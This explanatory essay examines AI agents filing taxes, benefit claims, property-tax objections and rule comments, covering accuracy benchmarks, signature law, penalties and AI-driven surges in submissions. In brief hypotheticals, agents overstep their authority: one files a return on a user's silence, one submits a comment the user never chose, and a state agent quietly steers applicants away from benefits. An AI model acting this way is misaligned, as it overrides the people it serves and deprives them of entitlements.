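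If Ruth goes to a tax firm, the firm may enter the PIN for her, and its software may generate the digits. She must first sign Form 8879 to authorise this. An early draft of the form's December 2026 revision, which the IRS has published for information, lists five totals from the return: adjusted gross income, total tax, tax withheld, the refund and the amount owed. Below them, the taxpayer declares under penalty of perjury that she has examined a copy of the return and that it is true, correct and complete. The firm must have the signed form before it transmits anything, and must keep it for three years.

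This arrangement shows that the IRS already accepts software entering a signature, as long as the taxpayer has authorised it. If Ruth files through a firm, she can't sign in January for a return that doesn't exist yet, because the firm has to fill in the five totals before she signs. If the firm prepared the return, she is also supposed to review it before signing, and the firm must give her a corrected form if it changes the return afterwards.

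The draft instructions also make the taxpayer responsible for checking the direct-deposit details. Doing so could reveal that a thief's bank account has been entered, but the account number isn't among the five totals, so the taxpayer would have to look for it in the return. On a joint return, a spouse who is present may not choose or enter an absent spouse's PIN, so an agent that prepares the return for a husband can't treat his approval as his wife's.

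### When somebody else may sign

Ruth might prefer to let her brother Paul deal with the IRS. She could authorize him with Form 2848, the agency's power of attorney form, because a brother is among the relatives who may represent a taxpayer. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 2848* (2021) require her to name the type of tax, the form number and the years, and the agency returns any form that says "All years" or "All taxes". For the taxes and years she listed, Paul could read her confidential tax records and sign agreements, consents and waivers, but he couldn't have her refund paid into his own account.

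He also couldn't sign her income tax return merely because she asked him to. Under Treasury Regulation 1.6012-1(a)(5), another person may sign it only in these cases:

- The taxpayer is unable to sign because of disease or injury.
- The taxpayer has been continuously outside the United States for at least 60 days before the filing deadline.
- The IRS has given specific permission for some other good cause.

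The power of attorney must state which reason applies and accompany the return. If Paul files electronically, he mails the power of attorney separately with a cover form. Ruth could have Paul sign if she spent January to May working in Portugal, but not if she just disliked doing her taxes. An AI agent couldn't sign in either case, because the instructions only let Ruth authorise a representative, who must be an individual eligible to practise before the IRS, or another person acting as her agent for the signature alone.

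Paul could waive some of Ruth's rights in an audit but could not sign the return that led to it. One explanation is that a representative mostly argues about facts already on the record, while the taxpayer first puts those facts on the record in the return.

Paid tax preparers have no authority to legally bind their clients. In 2011 the IRS tried to require them to pass an exam and take yearly courses, relying on a statute that lets the Treasury regulate "representatives of persons" who appear before it. Three preparers sued, and in *Loving v. IRS* (2014) the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for them. The court reasoned that a representative is traditionally an agent with authority to bind others, which preparers lack. *Drawing the Line* (2026), from the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility, quotes its conclusion that "tax-return preparers are not agents." A preparer fills in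 the return, and the taxpayer adopts it by signing.

This ruling implies that software that only prepares a return doesn't need the legal capacity to bind anyone, because a human preparer doesn't bind anyone either. The ruling also leaves a gap in supervision. Federal law doesn't require paid preparers to pass an exam, and Circular 230, the IRS's main set of conduct rules for tax professionals, doesn't cover someone who only prepares returns. The Electronic Tax Administration Advisory Committee has asked Congress to let the IRS regulate paid preparers. If Congress agrees, it will also have to decide whether a company that sells an AI tax agent counts as a paid preparer.

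### How often agents get the return right

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), the earliest widely used test, covered only calculation. Language models were given 51 invented cases for tax year 2024, with every figure they needed. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got all the checked lines right in 32% of its attempts.

Many of the errors were tiny. The IRS requires people with taxable income under $100,000 to look up their tax in a table, but the models often applied the percentage rates directly. In one case Claude Opus 4 calculated $2,789 instead of the table's $2,792. Other errors were worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash mixed up the lines on a form for a health-insurance credit and used the wrong poverty level, and the mistake carried through the rest of the return. Bock and colleagues work for a company that sells a tax engine, so they had an interest in showing that models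 needed one.

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, ran newer models on TaxCalcBench cases for tax year 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 got 38% of returns right unaided and 66% when it could search the web. The researchers also tried having the model write a tax program instead of working out each return itself:

1. An ordinary program extracted every box that affects the calculation from the tax forms, along with its definition.
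2. The model read the official instructions and wrote a small function to calculate each box.
3. The system ran these functions on completed returns from an open-source tax package and compared the results box by box.
4. Where a box was wrong, the model rewrote only that function, and the system ran everything again.
5. When all the boxes matched, the researchers froze the program and tried it on the TaxCalcBench returns, which had played no part in its development.

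GPT-6's program got all of those returns right. Programs written by other models did less well, with Claude Opus 5.5's getting 85% right. Judging by the percentages, one comparison used 50 returns and the other 40, so the gap between 66% and 100% isn't exact, but the ten missing returns can't fully explain it. GPT-6 can apparently write a tax calculator that is more reliable than its own calculations, which supports the approach of the companies that use an engine for the arithmetic.

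A correct calculation doesn't help if the agent never learned that the taxpayer's niece lives with them. *TaxLab*, a benchmark from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, covers more of the job. Its 55 cases for tax year 2025 are based on 3,142 rules, each of which ties one field on a form to an official source. A certified public accountant (CPA) designed ten model cases, and a language model generated further sets of facts. The researchers ran the rules to produce the correct returns, and a CPA reviewed all 55.

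In each case, the agent gets some of the taxpayer's facts, a collection of IRS guidance and an empty workbook, and has 30 minutes. It must get the other facts by questioning a simulated taxpayer, who answers only what is asked. If Ruth's return were a case, the agent would have to think to ask whether anyone else used the room.

DAPLab tested nine models. Claude Opus 5.5 did best at getting every key field in a return right, with 64.0%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score for the final outcome on Form 1040, at 81.8%. The two measures differ because some errors don't affect the total. For instance, a wrong figure for medical expenses doesn't change the tax if the taxpayer takes the standard deduction. But the taxpayer declares that the whole return is correct, and an error that doesn't affect this year's tax, such as a wrong figure for a loss carried forward, may change next year's.

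| Test | What the model had to do | Best share of returns fully right |
|---|---|---|
| TaxCalcBench, July 2025 | Calculate from complete inputs | 32% |
| Han and colleagues' rerun, October 2026 | Calculate from complete inputs, with web search | 66% |
| The same rerun, using a program that the model wrote | Write the rules as code, then run the code | 100% |
| TaxLab, tax year 2025 | Find missing facts by asking, then complete the return | 64.0% |

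The first two rows suggest that models have improved, though the tax year and web access also changed. TaxLab uses different cases, tools and scoring, so its 64.0% does not show whether agents have got better or worse since the TaxCalcBench tests.

### From test scores to Ruth's return

Fable 5.1 had the highest score for individual fields in TaxLab, 91.9%. A return has many fields, so the chance of getting all of them right is lower. If each field has a 92% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance of getting ten fields right is about 43%, and the chance of getting twenty right is about 19%.

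Errors probably cluster in certain returns rather than occurring independently. If they were independent, 92% accuracy per field would leave 64% of returns fully correct only if each return had five or six key fields. An agent that gets somebody's filing status wrong will get several fields in that return wrong, while other returns are unaffected. DAPLab found that errors also cluster by topic, with Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental expenses 5.2 times its average. A product could use such results to send the difficult topics to a human and let the agent handle the others.

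Review should remove some of the errors. If 36% of drafts contain at least one error and a reviewer catches and corrects half of the faulty returns, 18% of all returns still reach the IRS with an error. The one-half is only an assumption. The share caught might be higher if an accountant checks the return against the source documents, or lower if the taxpayer just skims a summary. A second AI agent, like the one TaxGPT uses, will help less if it tends to misread the same rules as the first.

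The 18% and 36% error rates can't be applied to all AI-prepared returns in the United States, because DAPLab chose its cases to cover all 63 of the tax issues in its rules. A typical pair of its cases has only about a fifth of its issues in common, while real returns are much more alike. Most people have wages, perhaps some bank interest, and the standard deduction, so the error rate for them could be far lower. To estimate a national rate, researchers would have to draw real returns at random or weight the test cases by how common each situation is.

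Unlike the simulated taxpayer, real ones also lose forms, misunderstand questions and misremember things, which would push up the real error rate. For example, Ruth might say that nobody else uses the room because she doesn't think of her niece's weekend visits as "use".

Human preparers also make many mistakes. In 2014, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office posed as taxpayers and visited 19 paid preparers. Only two calculated the correct refund. The sample was too small to represent the profession, and the investigators had picked situations that preparers were likely to get wrong. Still, Ruth would learn more from a trial in which accountants and agents prepared the same returns than from an agent's score alone.

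### Who pays for an error

Suppose the home-office deduction lowered Ruth's tax by $1,200, and the IRS disallows it because the room is also a guest room. She owes the $1,200 and interest on it no matter who made the mistake. The IRS can add an accuracy penalty of 20% of the underpayment, here $240, if she was negligent or disregarded the rules. The same rate applies to a substantial understatement of tax, which for most individuals is more than both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax.

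Ruth can avoid the penalty by showing that she had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. Relying on a tax professional can be enough. The Tax Court, which hears disputes with the IRS, normally asks whether the adviser was competent, whether the taxpayer supplied the necessary information, and whether she actually relied on the advice. The regulations define advice as the analysis or conclusion of "a person" other than the taxpayer, so it is hard to base this defence on a chatbot's answer. If an accountant reviews the agent's draft and advises Ruth on the deduction, she can use that advice in her defence, which she probably couldn't do with the agent's answer alone.

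Taxpayers who blamed conventional software have mostly lost. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court upheld a penalty and remarked that tax software is only as good as the information its user puts in. But in *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), the court removed the penalty. Olsen had entered an item of income incorrectly while copying from an unfamiliar form, and the program's checks didn't catch the error. The court accepted that this was an isolated, honest mistake by someone who had tried to get the return right. It decided the case under a simplified procedure for small cases, so the decision isn't a precedent.

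The reasoning in *Bunney* is harder to apply to AI agents, because an agent may choose the inputs as well as process them. If Ruth supplied a clear document, checked the draft and missed one figure that the agent had copied wrongly, her position would be close to Olsen's, and arguably better, since the agent made the mistake. Her position on the spare room would be weaker, because even if the agent never asked about it, a judge could say that reading the return would have reminded her of her niece.

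Taxpayers generally cannot escape a late-filing penalty by showing that they relied on someone else to file on time. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), an executor had hired a lawyer to handle an estate and asked him several times about the tax return. The lawyer left the deadline off his calendar and filed about three months late. The Supreme Court held that relying on him was not reasonable cause for excusing the penalty. It reasoned that taxpayers may depend on an expert to tell them what the law requires, but anyone can find out a due date and make sure the return is filed. In *Lee v. United States* (2023), the federal appeals court in Atlanta applied this rule to electronic filing, after an accountant had failed to submit a client's returns for three years.

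If an agent fails to resubmit a rejected return, Ruth is in much the same position. The late-filing penalty is normally 5% of the unpaid tax for each month or part of a month, up to 25%. If she owes $3,000 and the return is six weeks late, she is charged for two months, or $300. She would have little chance of avoiding the penalty by blaming software, since the courts wouldn't let people avoid it by blaming a lawyer or an accountant. Her best protection is to check for the IRS's acceptance herself instead of trusting the agent's report.

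Tax professionals who use AI have separate duties to the IRS. In June 2026 its Office of Professional Responsibility issued alert 2026-19 on how Circular 230 applies to them. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*, practitioners remain fully responsible for work they do with AI. They must verify the facts, citations and calculations it produces, and understand how their tools work and where errors may arise. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* adds that when a practitioner gives written advice, relying on an opaque system "may be unreasonable". Read strictly, that could cover most language models, so in practice practitioners need to check the answer against the law and the client's documents.

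According to the alert, practitioners also shouldn't bill clients for hours that the AI saved them, and those who put client data into an unsecured public system risk civil and criminal penalties. A practitioner who breaks the Circular 230 rules can face censure, suspension, disbarment from practice before the IRS or a fine.

A person who uses a consumer app has no practitioner to hold to these duties. Perplexity says its output is for reference only and is not legal tax advice. Some sellers accept part of the risk. Accounting Today's *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* reports that Magnetic guarantees the accuracy of each whole return, but its customers are accounting firms. The guarantee therefore doesn't give Ruth a claim against Magnetic, and she would have to seek any compensation from her accountant.

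### A return that the state fills in

In some countries, the government does much of the work that Americans are now handing to agents. In Norway, employers, banks and other institutions report people's income, savings and debts to the tax administration, which uses them to fill in each taxpayer's return. Taxpayers are supposed to check the return and add whatever is missing. If an employee or pensioner does nothing by the deadline, the administration treats the return as filed. A self-employed person like Ruth has to complete and submit hers.

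Many Norwegian taxpayers presumably never open the return, so the system doesn't stop people from approving things without reading them. It does make inattention less dangerous, because the figures come from institutions with a legal duty to report them, not from the taxpayer's own software. If Ruth's agent filed a return because she hadn't replied to its message, the agent would have both chosen the figures and decided that her silence was consent.

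A Norwegian employee's AI agent would also have a smaller job. It could compare the official return with the person's records and point out a missing deduction. If the agent made a mistake, it would usually get one line of the return wrong and leave the official figures intact.

The United States couldn't copy this with better software alone, because the IRS gets many of the necessary figures too late. Card processors and pension payers have until March 31 to send it their forms, although the taxpayer receives a copy by the end of January. By March 31, people have already filed more than 80 million returns, the Electronic Tax Administration Advisory Committee estimates from 2021 data. In February, Ruth's agent may have more information about her card income than the IRS does. The committee wants Congress to move the deadline to January 31, as it did for wage forms in 2015.

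It also recommends letting authenticated third parties retrieve a taxpayer's forms from the IRS on demand. A tax firm, or perhaps one day an agent with its own credentials, could then start from the official figures instead of photographs of paper forms. That would reduce copying errors, but Ruth would still have to supply the facts about her spare room, as a self-employed Norwegian does.

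## Benefit applications, legal claims and other government forms

Tax offices expect a return from most adults and already hold many of their figures, but benefit offices and courts usually wait for people to apply or file a claim. People who never apply get nothing and may not know what they missed. American families left $228 billion unclaimed across seven major benefit programmes in 2022, according to *Form-Filling Assistant*, a project page from Nava, a US company that builds software for public agencies. Agents that make applying easy could get some of that money to families, but they could also send offices far more applications than staff can read.

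### From finding a benefit to answering the follow-up letter

Suppose Ruth's brother Paul loses his job and asks an AI agent what help he can get. The agent compares his circumstances with the eligibility rules and suggests food stamps, officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). In a pilot by Nava, caseworkers used a similar chatbot for eligibility questions. It improved their accuracy by an estimated 40% on average, and by more on difficult questions, though they used it less over time.

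Next, the agent collects Paul's pay slips, lease and proof of identity, but it shouldn't wait for all of them before filing. Under federal rules, a SNAP application counts as filed once it has a name, an address and a signature, and the first month's benefit normally runs from the filing date. An agent that waited two weeks for the documents could cost Paul two weeks of benefits.

The agent can copy most of the answers from Paul's documents, but it has to ask him about the size of his household because no document settles that. Under SNAP, people who live together and usually buy and prepare food together count as one household. Paul shares a flat with a friend who earns a good wage. He probably qualifies if they buy and cook their food separately, but probably not if they usually do so together, because the friend's pay would then count as household income.

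Paul then certifies the form under penalty of perjury. He could name an authorised representative, an adult who knows his circumstances well enough to apply for him. SNAP's rules on this are looser than the tax rules that stop Paul from signing Ruth's return, but the representative must still be a person. Paul's household would have to repay any excess benefit caused by the representative's mistakes.

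After that, a caseworker interviews Paul, often by phone, and may write to ask for more proof by a set date. An agent with a synthetic voice could take the call, but the caseworker needs Paul's own account of who cooks. The agent is more useful with the letters, because it can watch for them and send a missing pay slip before the deadline.

Ruth learns from the county's notice that she can object to her property-tax assessment, and most of the evidence consists of public sale prices. The agent's main job is therefore to choose houses that closely resemble hers. A careless agent could pick the five cheapest sales nearby without noticing that two of the houses needed new roofs.

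### What pilots and tests have found

Nava built an agent that helps caseworkers fill in benefit applications and tried it in Riverside County, California. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers' service delivery* (2026) reports that about a dozen staff at the county's Children and Families Commission used it while helping families apply. The agent first scans a form and lists the missing information, so the caseworker can ask for documents such as a medical record while the family is still there. It then searches the organisation's databases and benefit systems, fills in the form, flags the fields it filled and explains why it chose the data. The caseworker corrects the entries and approves the application.

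An earlier version displayed its processing steps as it ran. Staff said this distracted them from their clients, so the developers moved them into a panel that caseworkers can open. That makes the flags more important, since a caseworker may see little else of how the tool reached an answer.

The pilot had ended by late August 2026, when Nava (2026) invited people to hear from caseworkers who had used the tool with real families. Route Fifty reports favourable staff reactions but no error rate.

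Error figures exist for other kinds of forms, but they vary widely. In *FormGym* (2025), whose forms include car-loan applications, an agent that operated the screen like a person achieved 21.1% accuracy and took 28 minutes per 100 fields. In *FormFactory* (2025), models completed fewer than 2% of web forms from start to finish. The models in both tests are now long out of date. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes software that fills in records during health-care calls. According to the software's developers, human reviewers had to correct 0.117% and 0.17% of the fields in two samples from late 2025.

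Better models probably explain only part of this gap. The agents in the first two tests had to find the right box on a web page, while the health-care software put answers into structured records. Most government portals are more like the web forms. Even at an error rate of 0.15% per field, a 150-field application would have about a one-in-five chance of containing a mistake if errors were independent. Checking recorded answers also doesn't reveal questions the software failed to ask. The tax test with a simulated taxpayer remains a better guide to government forms. The best model in that test got every key field right in 64% of returns.

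### The citizen's agent and the state's agent

Paul chose his own agent and can replace it, although its developer may have interests that conflict with his. A government can also supply an agent, which costs Paul nothing, may give him access to official records, and spares him from giving a private company his password.

The US government's main effort is America.gov, which launched on September 29, 2026. Scribner (2026) reports in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* that a White House design team built it, the General Services Administration runs it, and Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok power it. Visitors can ask questions without an account. They can also upload a letter from an agency and ask about it, as Oberoi (2026) explains in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*. According to the site, it will handle forms, applications and renewals by early 2027. Robles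 (2026) reports in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* that an executive order requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site.

Passport applications are due to go online first. Mary Bati, the design team's chief information officer, expects online applications to start in December 2026 and to be open to the "vast majority of Americans" by the end of 2027 (FedScoop, *Next up for America.gov?*, 2026). Users will prove their identity through Login.gov, the federal login service. The State Department also plans to pilot online applications for first-time applicants (Dille, *State Department to pilot online passport applications for first-time applicants*, 2026). These applicants have normally had to appear before an official and swear that the form is true, so the department will need another way to provide that safeguard if they no longer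 appear.

Until a portal can file forms, some visitors may think they have applied when they haven't. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* describes a virtual assistant for WIC, a US food programme for mothers and young children. Nearly half of the people who used it believed they were starting an application. When a benefit is paid from the filing date, people who apply later because of this misunderstanding lose money.

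In Ukraine, the first service that Diia.AI completed in its chat window was an income certificate, which users receive as an official document. The state already has the income figures, so there is little to dispute. Estonia's Bürokratt connects AI assistants across more than 18 public bodies and helps people find the right service, according to the Inter-American Development Bank. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* announces plans for agents that fill in forms and complete applications, perhaps as soon as 2027.

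A state-supplied agent is well suited to requesting a certificate or renewing a passport because the office has little reason to want the request to fail. Benefits are different because the office pays for every successful claim. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. A state's agent could protect such a budget without saying anything false, simply by answering an applicant's question about food stamps and never mentioning help with rent.

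Performance targets can have a similar effect. Route Fifty reports that, under new federal rules, the share of SNAP costs a state pays will depend on its payment error rate. That rate measures mistakes in the amounts people receive. Officials count wrongful refusals separately, so a state could lower its error rate with an agent that helps people with simple claims and discourages those with complicated ones.

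Paul might also want to think aloud before he applies. If he asks whether he would get more by cooking separately from his friend, he may just be trying to understand the rule, but an official who later read the question could take it as evidence that he planned to cheat. America.gov's information service doesn't require a login, but people will have to identify themselves for the transactions it adds later.

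Bati told an interviewer that the portal is a "doorway" and that her team doesn't decide passport applications. That separation helps, but her team and the office that decides the applications belong to the same executive branch. Scribner also reports that, at launch, the chatbot contradicted some of President Trump's claims, including by saying that Joe Biden won the 2020 election, and that it later began declining some political questions. Whatever the reason for that change, Paul would not easily notice a similar change in its answers about benefits.

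The state's agent is therefore the better choice for filling in facts the government already has, but people need help from someone else with a disputed claim. Ruth shouldn't let a county agent choose the comparable sales for her objection while the county is offering to settle at $410,000. A benefit office could let Paul download its agent's draft so that his own agent can check it before he signs. It could also keep his exploratory questions out of his case file.

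### Eighty-four surges

If an agent makes applying easy for one person, it does the same for everyone else. Schmitz and colleagues call it "flooding" when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service. Their definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

For their August 2026 paper, they searched 13 areas of government in 12 countries. A language model with web access proposed 2,288 services that AI use might be straining. Further model calls gathered evidence on the more promising ones and reviewed it sceptically, and a human checked each case before it entered the dataset. A case had to meet three conditions:

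- There was a plausible way for AI to make submissions to the service cheaper.
- Demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation.
- The government, or a reputable outside source, had attributed the change to AI.

The 84 cases came from 11 jurisdictions. Nineteen involved courts and legal services, 10 involved regulatory complaints and 9 involved benefits. In 87% of all cases, the main mechanism was easily produced AI text rather than agents using websites on their own. Submissions became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%, and both changes occurred in half.

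Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They do argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries to have independently made the same mistake. But officials follow the same news about AI, and an office with a backlog may find it easier to blame chatbots than its own staffing, so their judgements may not be very independent. The 87% figure may also be too high, because agents that fill in short forms are harder to notice.

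Most cases involve people using a service in good faith. In the US federal courts, for example, Schmitz and colleagues cite research that found a "dramatic increase" since 2022 in the share and length of cases brought by people without lawyers. But in Brazil, some people used AI-generated medical certificates to seek disability benefits, and a few organised campaigns submitted masses of freedom-of-information requests or challenges to voter registrations. In many US states, a voter can ask officials to check whether someone else on the roll is eligible. The challenger usually risks little, but an agent that prepares thousands of these challenges makes work for election officials and for the challenged voters, who may have to prove where they live. Limits that protect the agent's user would not protect these officials and voters.

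### German social courts and Dutch house valuations

Germany's social courts hear disputes over pensions, health insurance and benefits. People claiming benefits generally pay no court fee and don't need a lawyer at first, so the main obstacle used to be writing the claim. Some of these courts attribute most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long.

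People now contest refusals more often when a lot of money is at stake, but Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that their chances of winning have improved. Even if the success rate stays the same, a 50% rise in claims means that 50% more people win money they were entitled to. The court also has 50% more losing claims to read, so people with good claims wait longer.

The Dutch case is close to Ruth's. Dutch municipalities value every home, and owners can object. If an objection succeeds, the municipality may have to pay towards the cost of professional help, so firms offered to object for owners for free and collected that payment. These firms existed well before ChatGPT, so it is hard to tell how much AI added to the surge. The Netherlands then changed the law to stop such firms from collecting the payments on certain types of request. The change gives firms less reason to file in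 bulk, but it doesn't affect an owner who has a chatbot write her objection.

### Would agents flood Ruth's county?

Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk where a successful request is worth money and the difficulty of applying has kept people away. For example, suppose Ruth needs six hours to object to her tax assessment and values her time at $25 an hour, so objecting costs her $150. The $50,000 reduction she wants would save her $500 a year at a tax rate of 1%. Counting only the first year's savings, objecting is worthwhile if her chance of winning is above 30%. If an agent reduces the work to half an hour, her cost falls to $12.50 and objecting is worthwhile at any chance above 2.5%.

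The agent makes it worthwhile for Ruth to pursue a good claim she might have dropped, but it does the same for owners with very weak claims. Schmitz and colleagues' risk matrix draws mostly on theory and past surges, and nobody has yet tested it as a predictor. Of its 13 factors, the most relevant apply to Ruth's county as follows.

| Factor | Ruth's valuation objection | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
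| Capable agents are easy to get | A free chatbot can write the objection | Raises it |
| The service accepts what agents produce | The county takes free text, which Ruth can paste in even if it blocks automated browsers | Raises it |
| Effort has kept people away | Finding comparable sales takes hours | Raises it |
| Winning is valuable | A few hundred dollars, possibly for several years | Raises it somewhat |
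| The number of requests has a limit | One objection per house per year | Lowers it |
| The office can handle a surge | A small staff reads each objection | Makes a surge more harmful |
| The law requires an individual response | Each owner can ask for a hearing | Makes a surge more harmful |
| Success has a further cost | Lower valuations reduce revenue or shift tax to other owners | Makes a surge more harmful |

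The limit of one objection per house prevents endless filing, but it doesn't stop more owners from objecting. In a county with 40,000 houses, a rise from 2% to 6% of owners would mean 1,600 extra objections. At three hours each, these would take 4,800 hours, about a year's work for two or three full-time employees. Many counties first decide how much tax to raise and then divide it according to property values. In those counties, each successful objection slightly raises everyone else's bills, including those of people who didn't know they could object.

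### What governments can do, and who loses

Governments had responded explicitly to AI in 56% of the 84 cases, mostly with small measures. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added obstacles such as access limits in 14, and redesigned part of the service in 13. South Korean courts, for example, created a service for verifying case numbers. Schmitz and colleagues think the available responses would stop most flooding, but each leaves somebody worse off.

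| Response | What it can achieve | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | They quickly deter weak claims, though many places forbid them for welfare applications | People with little money, including those with good claims |
| In-person appointments, or no online filing | Software can't complete the process alone | People with disabilities, inflexible jobs or a long journey |
| Rate limits | They stop one person from filing in bulk | People who need the service often, such as journalists requesting records |
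| Identity checks | They make rate limits enforceable and expose invented claimants | People without the right documents or a suitable phone |
| Smaller benefits or narrower eligibility | They reduce the reward however good agents become | Everyone entitled to the benefit, with or without an agent |
| Redesign | Structured forms and known data make each case quicker to handle | Taxpayers, who fund it in advance, and people whose circumstances don't fit the form |
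| AI processing | The office can handle more cases without matching increases in staff | People with unusual cases, if the software misjudges them |

A fee can burden people unevenly. Suppose Ruth's county charges $30 and refunds it to owners who win. With the agent's help, Ruth should object if her chance of winning is above about 8%, so the fee discourages only very weak claims. But if a neighbour with a small house could save just $50 a year, the fee raises the chance of winning he needs to make objecting worthwhile from 25% to 53%, so he might sensibly drop a claim he had an even chance of winning.

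Identity checks work better for some of the problem. With them, the county can enforce a limit of one objection per house without knowing whether Ruth or her agent typed it. Schmitz and colleagues recommend auditing services to find the most exposed ones, preparing identity checks for those, and clarifying which responses the law allows. But identity checks would not stop a genuine claimant from sending a 4,000-page letter. A court could set a page limit or ask for the main facts in separate boxes, as long as people with complicated cases still had room to explain them.

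AI processing raises the conflict of interest again, because the office that decides the claim also chooses the software that reads it. Some uses are modest, such as Brazil's tools for detecting fake medical certificates. Letting software refuse claims would be a much bigger step, and many countries' laws restrict automated decisions. If Paul's agent wrote the application and the state's agent refused it, a human official might not look at the case until Paul appealed.

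Redesign could remove the need for some applications. Robles's *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov* (2026) describes a proposal from former officials to change the systems that determine eligibility and enrol people in benefits, instead of only adding a portal. Ruth's county could do something similar by comparing its valuations with recent sales before it sends notices. If it corrected her $420,000 figure, neither she nor her agent would have to object. Schmitz and colleagues warn that large redesigns can take years, so an office already facing a surge is more likely to charge a fee.

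## Submitting comments on proposed rules

Ruth's county can charge a fee to deter weak objections, but a federal agency would struggle to justify charging for comments on a proposed rule, because the law requires it to ask for them. Anyone may comment, usually through a short web form that doesn't check who they are. Of Ruth's four tasks, commenting is the easiest to hand to an agent and the easiest for a stranger to do in her name.

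### What a comment does in law

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets out how most federal agencies make rules. An agency publishes its proposal, invites written comments, and later publishes the final rule with an explanation. Agencies must consider all relevant submissions and put them in a public docket, the online file for the rule, according to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure.

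Courts also require agencies to respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Roughly, a comment is significant if it raises a point that, if correct, would call for a change in the rule. A court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored such a point.

Suppose the proposed rule would make self-employed people in Ruth's trade keep client records for seven years instead of three, and the agency estimates that this will cost each business $40 a year. Ruth sends a price list showing that the storage she needs costs $400. The agency must correct its estimate, defend it, or explain why the rule is worth having anyway. If 10,000 other people write only "I oppose this rule", the agency can answer them all in one sentence. It could lawfully adopt the rule even if every comment opposed it, as long as the agency's reasons were sound.

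Ruth's argument about storage costs would be just as good if a program had written it or she had left out her name. Her authorship matters more if she adds that she has 60 clients and keeps their files in the spare room, because those details are evidence only if they come from someone who knows them to be true. A comment shows public support or opposition only if a real person holds the opinion it expresses.

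### Why volume still sways decisions

Companies pay a lot of money to have comments submitted, even though the number of comments has no legal weight. One reason is that many rules depend on value judgements, such as how much cost is acceptable for cleaner air, and officials want to know what the public will tolerate. Some of those officials are elected, and others have already decided and want to cite public support.

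The number of comments also used to be a rough measure of how much people cared. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon says that public engagement relies on "some friction, some effort" to show that an opinion matters to someone. Sending 20,000 letters takes about ten years of full-time work if each takes an hour to write, but only about 111 hours if people send a ready-made letter in 20 seconds. An agent with a standing instruction could send one without taking any of its user's time, and an official who sees only the total can't tell how much effort the letters took.

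A large docket also takes up the agency's time. The agency can answer identical letters together, but when every letter is worded differently, staff have to look through all of them for any significant point whose handling the agency might later have to defend in court.

### How Ruth's name could get onto a comment

The most obvious abuse is forgery. Suppose a firm takes Ruth's name and address from a marketing list and uses them to submit a comment supporting the records rule, which she has never heard of. The comment misleads the agency about her opinion, and she may later find her name in a public docket beside a view she dislikes. The agency can still consider any argument the comment makes. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommended that agencies let people report comments falsely submitted in their names and ask to have them removed or anonymised.

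Consent can be real but too vague or too old to authorize a comment. Suppose Ruth entered a prize draw two years ago and ticked a box allowing "partners" to contact officials on her behalf. That would hardly give the firm actual authority, because nobody could infer from a prize draw that she opposes a rule that didn't exist yet. The tick might help the firm deny forgery, but the comment still wouldn't reflect her opinion.

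An AI agent can cause the same problem without a marketing firm. If Ruth tells it in January to "comment on anything that affects my business", it may file an objection to the records rule in June. She authorised it to comment, but might have welcomed the rule because it would hurt careless competitors. For the comment to express her view, she has to know about the proposal and choose a side.

Advocacy groups often ask supporters to send a letter the group has written. Salsa Labs, which sells software for such campaigns, explains that organisers can fill in the comment beforehand and stop supporters from editing it, so that the agency receives many identical copies. If Ruth trusts her trade association and sends its letter without reading it, her opposition is genuine, and the agency can treat the letter like a signature on a petition.

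That changes if AI rewrites the letter for each supporter, because the varied wording hides the campaign and makes 5,000 letters look like the work of people who each thought about the rule separately. The software might also add an invented story about a flooded filing cabinet to Ruth's letter. Her opposition would still be genuine, but she would have sent a federal agency false evidence without reading it, exposing herself to the legal risks that Puente and Squires faced.

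A comment that Ruth shapes herself with AI help is acceptable. She explains what the rule would cost her, the agent finds the relevant part of the proposal and drafts a letter, and she corrects it. Lawyers and trade associations have long done this for people who could afford them. She still has to check that the agent hasn't changed "about 60 clients" to "more than 100". She should also ask it for the best arguments in favour of the rule before settling on a position, because an agent that presents only objections may choose her side for her.

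### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's 2021 report found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*.

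Both sides had fake support. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced more than 8.5 million comments in favour of the repeal. Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General* that a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments against it, and that investigators couldn't trace another 1.6 million.

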